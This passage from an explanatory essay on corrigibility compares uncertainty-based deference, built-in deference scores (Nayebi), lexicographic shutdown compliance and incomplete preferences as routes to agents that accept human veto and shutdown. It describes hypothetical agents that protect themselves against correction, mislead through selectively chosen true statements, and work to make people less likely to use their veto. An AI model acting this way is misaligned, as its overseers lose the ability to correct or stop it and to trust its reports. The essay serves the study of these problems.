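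Russell also argues that a small error would do little harm. If the agent's utility function differed from the true one by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. How reassuring this is depends on how the difference is measured. If two utility functions differ by at most 0.1 points out of 100 for every outcome, pursuing the wrong one loses at most 0.2 points. But if the difference is measured by the number of missing features, a small one can still cause a large loss, since a robot that weighs a thousand features correctly and lacks only the one for tilt can spill every cup.

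Russell's remaining reply is that continuing to observe is an act, so if it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, the agent has a reason to ask permission. Yudkowsky answers that the agent can foresee when its information will run out and will protect itself in advance. Russell's point holds as long as the agent expects people's answers to be informative, so uncertainty could give people some control for a while, and they could use that time to improve the demonstrator model. The driver's assistant shows that this period may be short. An agent with a long future also has good reason to gather more data before acting, but more data would not change the pseudo-true reward.

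### Making deference a separate priority

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference as leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when the system believes it understands better what is right. Uncertainty alone cannot produce such deference, so designers would have to build it in. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown, without first making the agent pursue human utility.

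Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores and has it maximise their weighted sum:

$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5.$$

- $U_1$, for deference, is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- $U_2$ penalises changes to the chance that the off switch works.
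- $U_3$ is 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$ penalises acts that change what would be achievable afterwards.
- $U_5$ is the value of the task, which must lie between −$B$ and $B$.

Suppose $B$ is 10 and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval loses the agent 86 points on deference and gains it at most 85 elsewhere: 44 on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 20 on the task. It can't gain points for keeping the switch usable, because waiting already gets the best score for that. The agent therefore waits. Its beliefs about what people want affect only the task score, so it waits even if it is certain of a wrong reward.

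Waiting helps only if people use the veto well. Nayebi proves that an obedient agent can still be harmful, and guarantees a benefit only if the human stops every act that is worse than shutdown given what she knows. The truthfulness score does not penalise omissions, so an agent with a wrong task reward could make a bad plan look good by choosing which true statements to make. *The Veto Variable* argues more generally that an agent with settled goals benefits from making people less likely to use their veto, and can often do so without harming anyone.

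The scores must also be very accurate. To guarantee a risk of failure below 1% with the weights above, the learned total must be within about 0.001 points of the correct one, even with perfect planning. The theorem requires this accuracy in every possible history, so a low average error on test data would not be enough. Larger gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but the stated conditions can hold only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/9, meaning that the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. An agent that short-sighted would have little reason to protect its future anyway. The bound follows because one safety margin, which is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, has to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a sum larger than $4\alpha_4$.

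*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoids the need to limit the task's value by ranking options first by whether they comply with a shutdown order, and considering the task only to break ties. By contrast, a finite bonus for complying can fail when the values of several tasks add up. For example, a bonus of 15 outweighs one task worth 10 but not two. The paper assumes that the order is clear and that the surroundings can handle a shutdown, as when a pilot can take over from an autopilot. It leaves open how to implement the ranking.

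In the earlier example, built-in deference lowers the average value from 0.70 to 0.61 for an agent that knows each act's value, but raises it from 0.50 to 0.61 for an agent that mistakenly thinks every act is good. If these are the only two possibilities, built-in deference raises the expected value when the chance that the agent is the mistaken one is above 45%. If the human errs only 1% of the time, that threshold falls to 4.5%. Larger possible harms would lower it further.

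### Incomplete preferences

The same paper argues that an agent needs to represent incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty. Preferences are incomplete when a person considers neither of two options better but doesn't consider them equally good either. Suppose a fast route scores 3 for speed and 1 for comfort, while a slow route scores 1 for speed and 2 for comfort. A driver has no fixed view of how much comfort to give up for speed. If forced to choose, she settles on a weight for speed that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and puts the rest on comfort. She then picks the fast route two-thirds of the time.

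A robot that assumes a single utility function would conclude that the demonstrator prefers the fast route and errs a third of the time. If it were certain of this, it would take the fast route without asking, although she has made no mistakes. Developers can create the same false impression of error when they make annotators choose between two language model responses with no option to call them incomparable.

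If the driver can say that neither route is better, the robot can learn separate utility functions for speed and comfort. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that no other action can then dominate deferring to a rational person, even if the robot is certain. The robot may defer but does not have to, because acting alone may also be undominated. If the person's judgements are noisy and the robot is certain, deferring is always dominated. The paper predicts that robots will defer more often when they have several utility functions to learn, because several are harder to estimate than one, but this reason also weakens as they learn.

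An agent might also accept shutdown because its preferences are incomplete. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between shutting down earlier and later. *The Veto Variable* assumes complete preferences and acknowledges that its argument does not apply to these agents. They would not need to remain uncertain about what people want, but designers would have to create this gap in the agents' preferences and ensure that further training did not close it.
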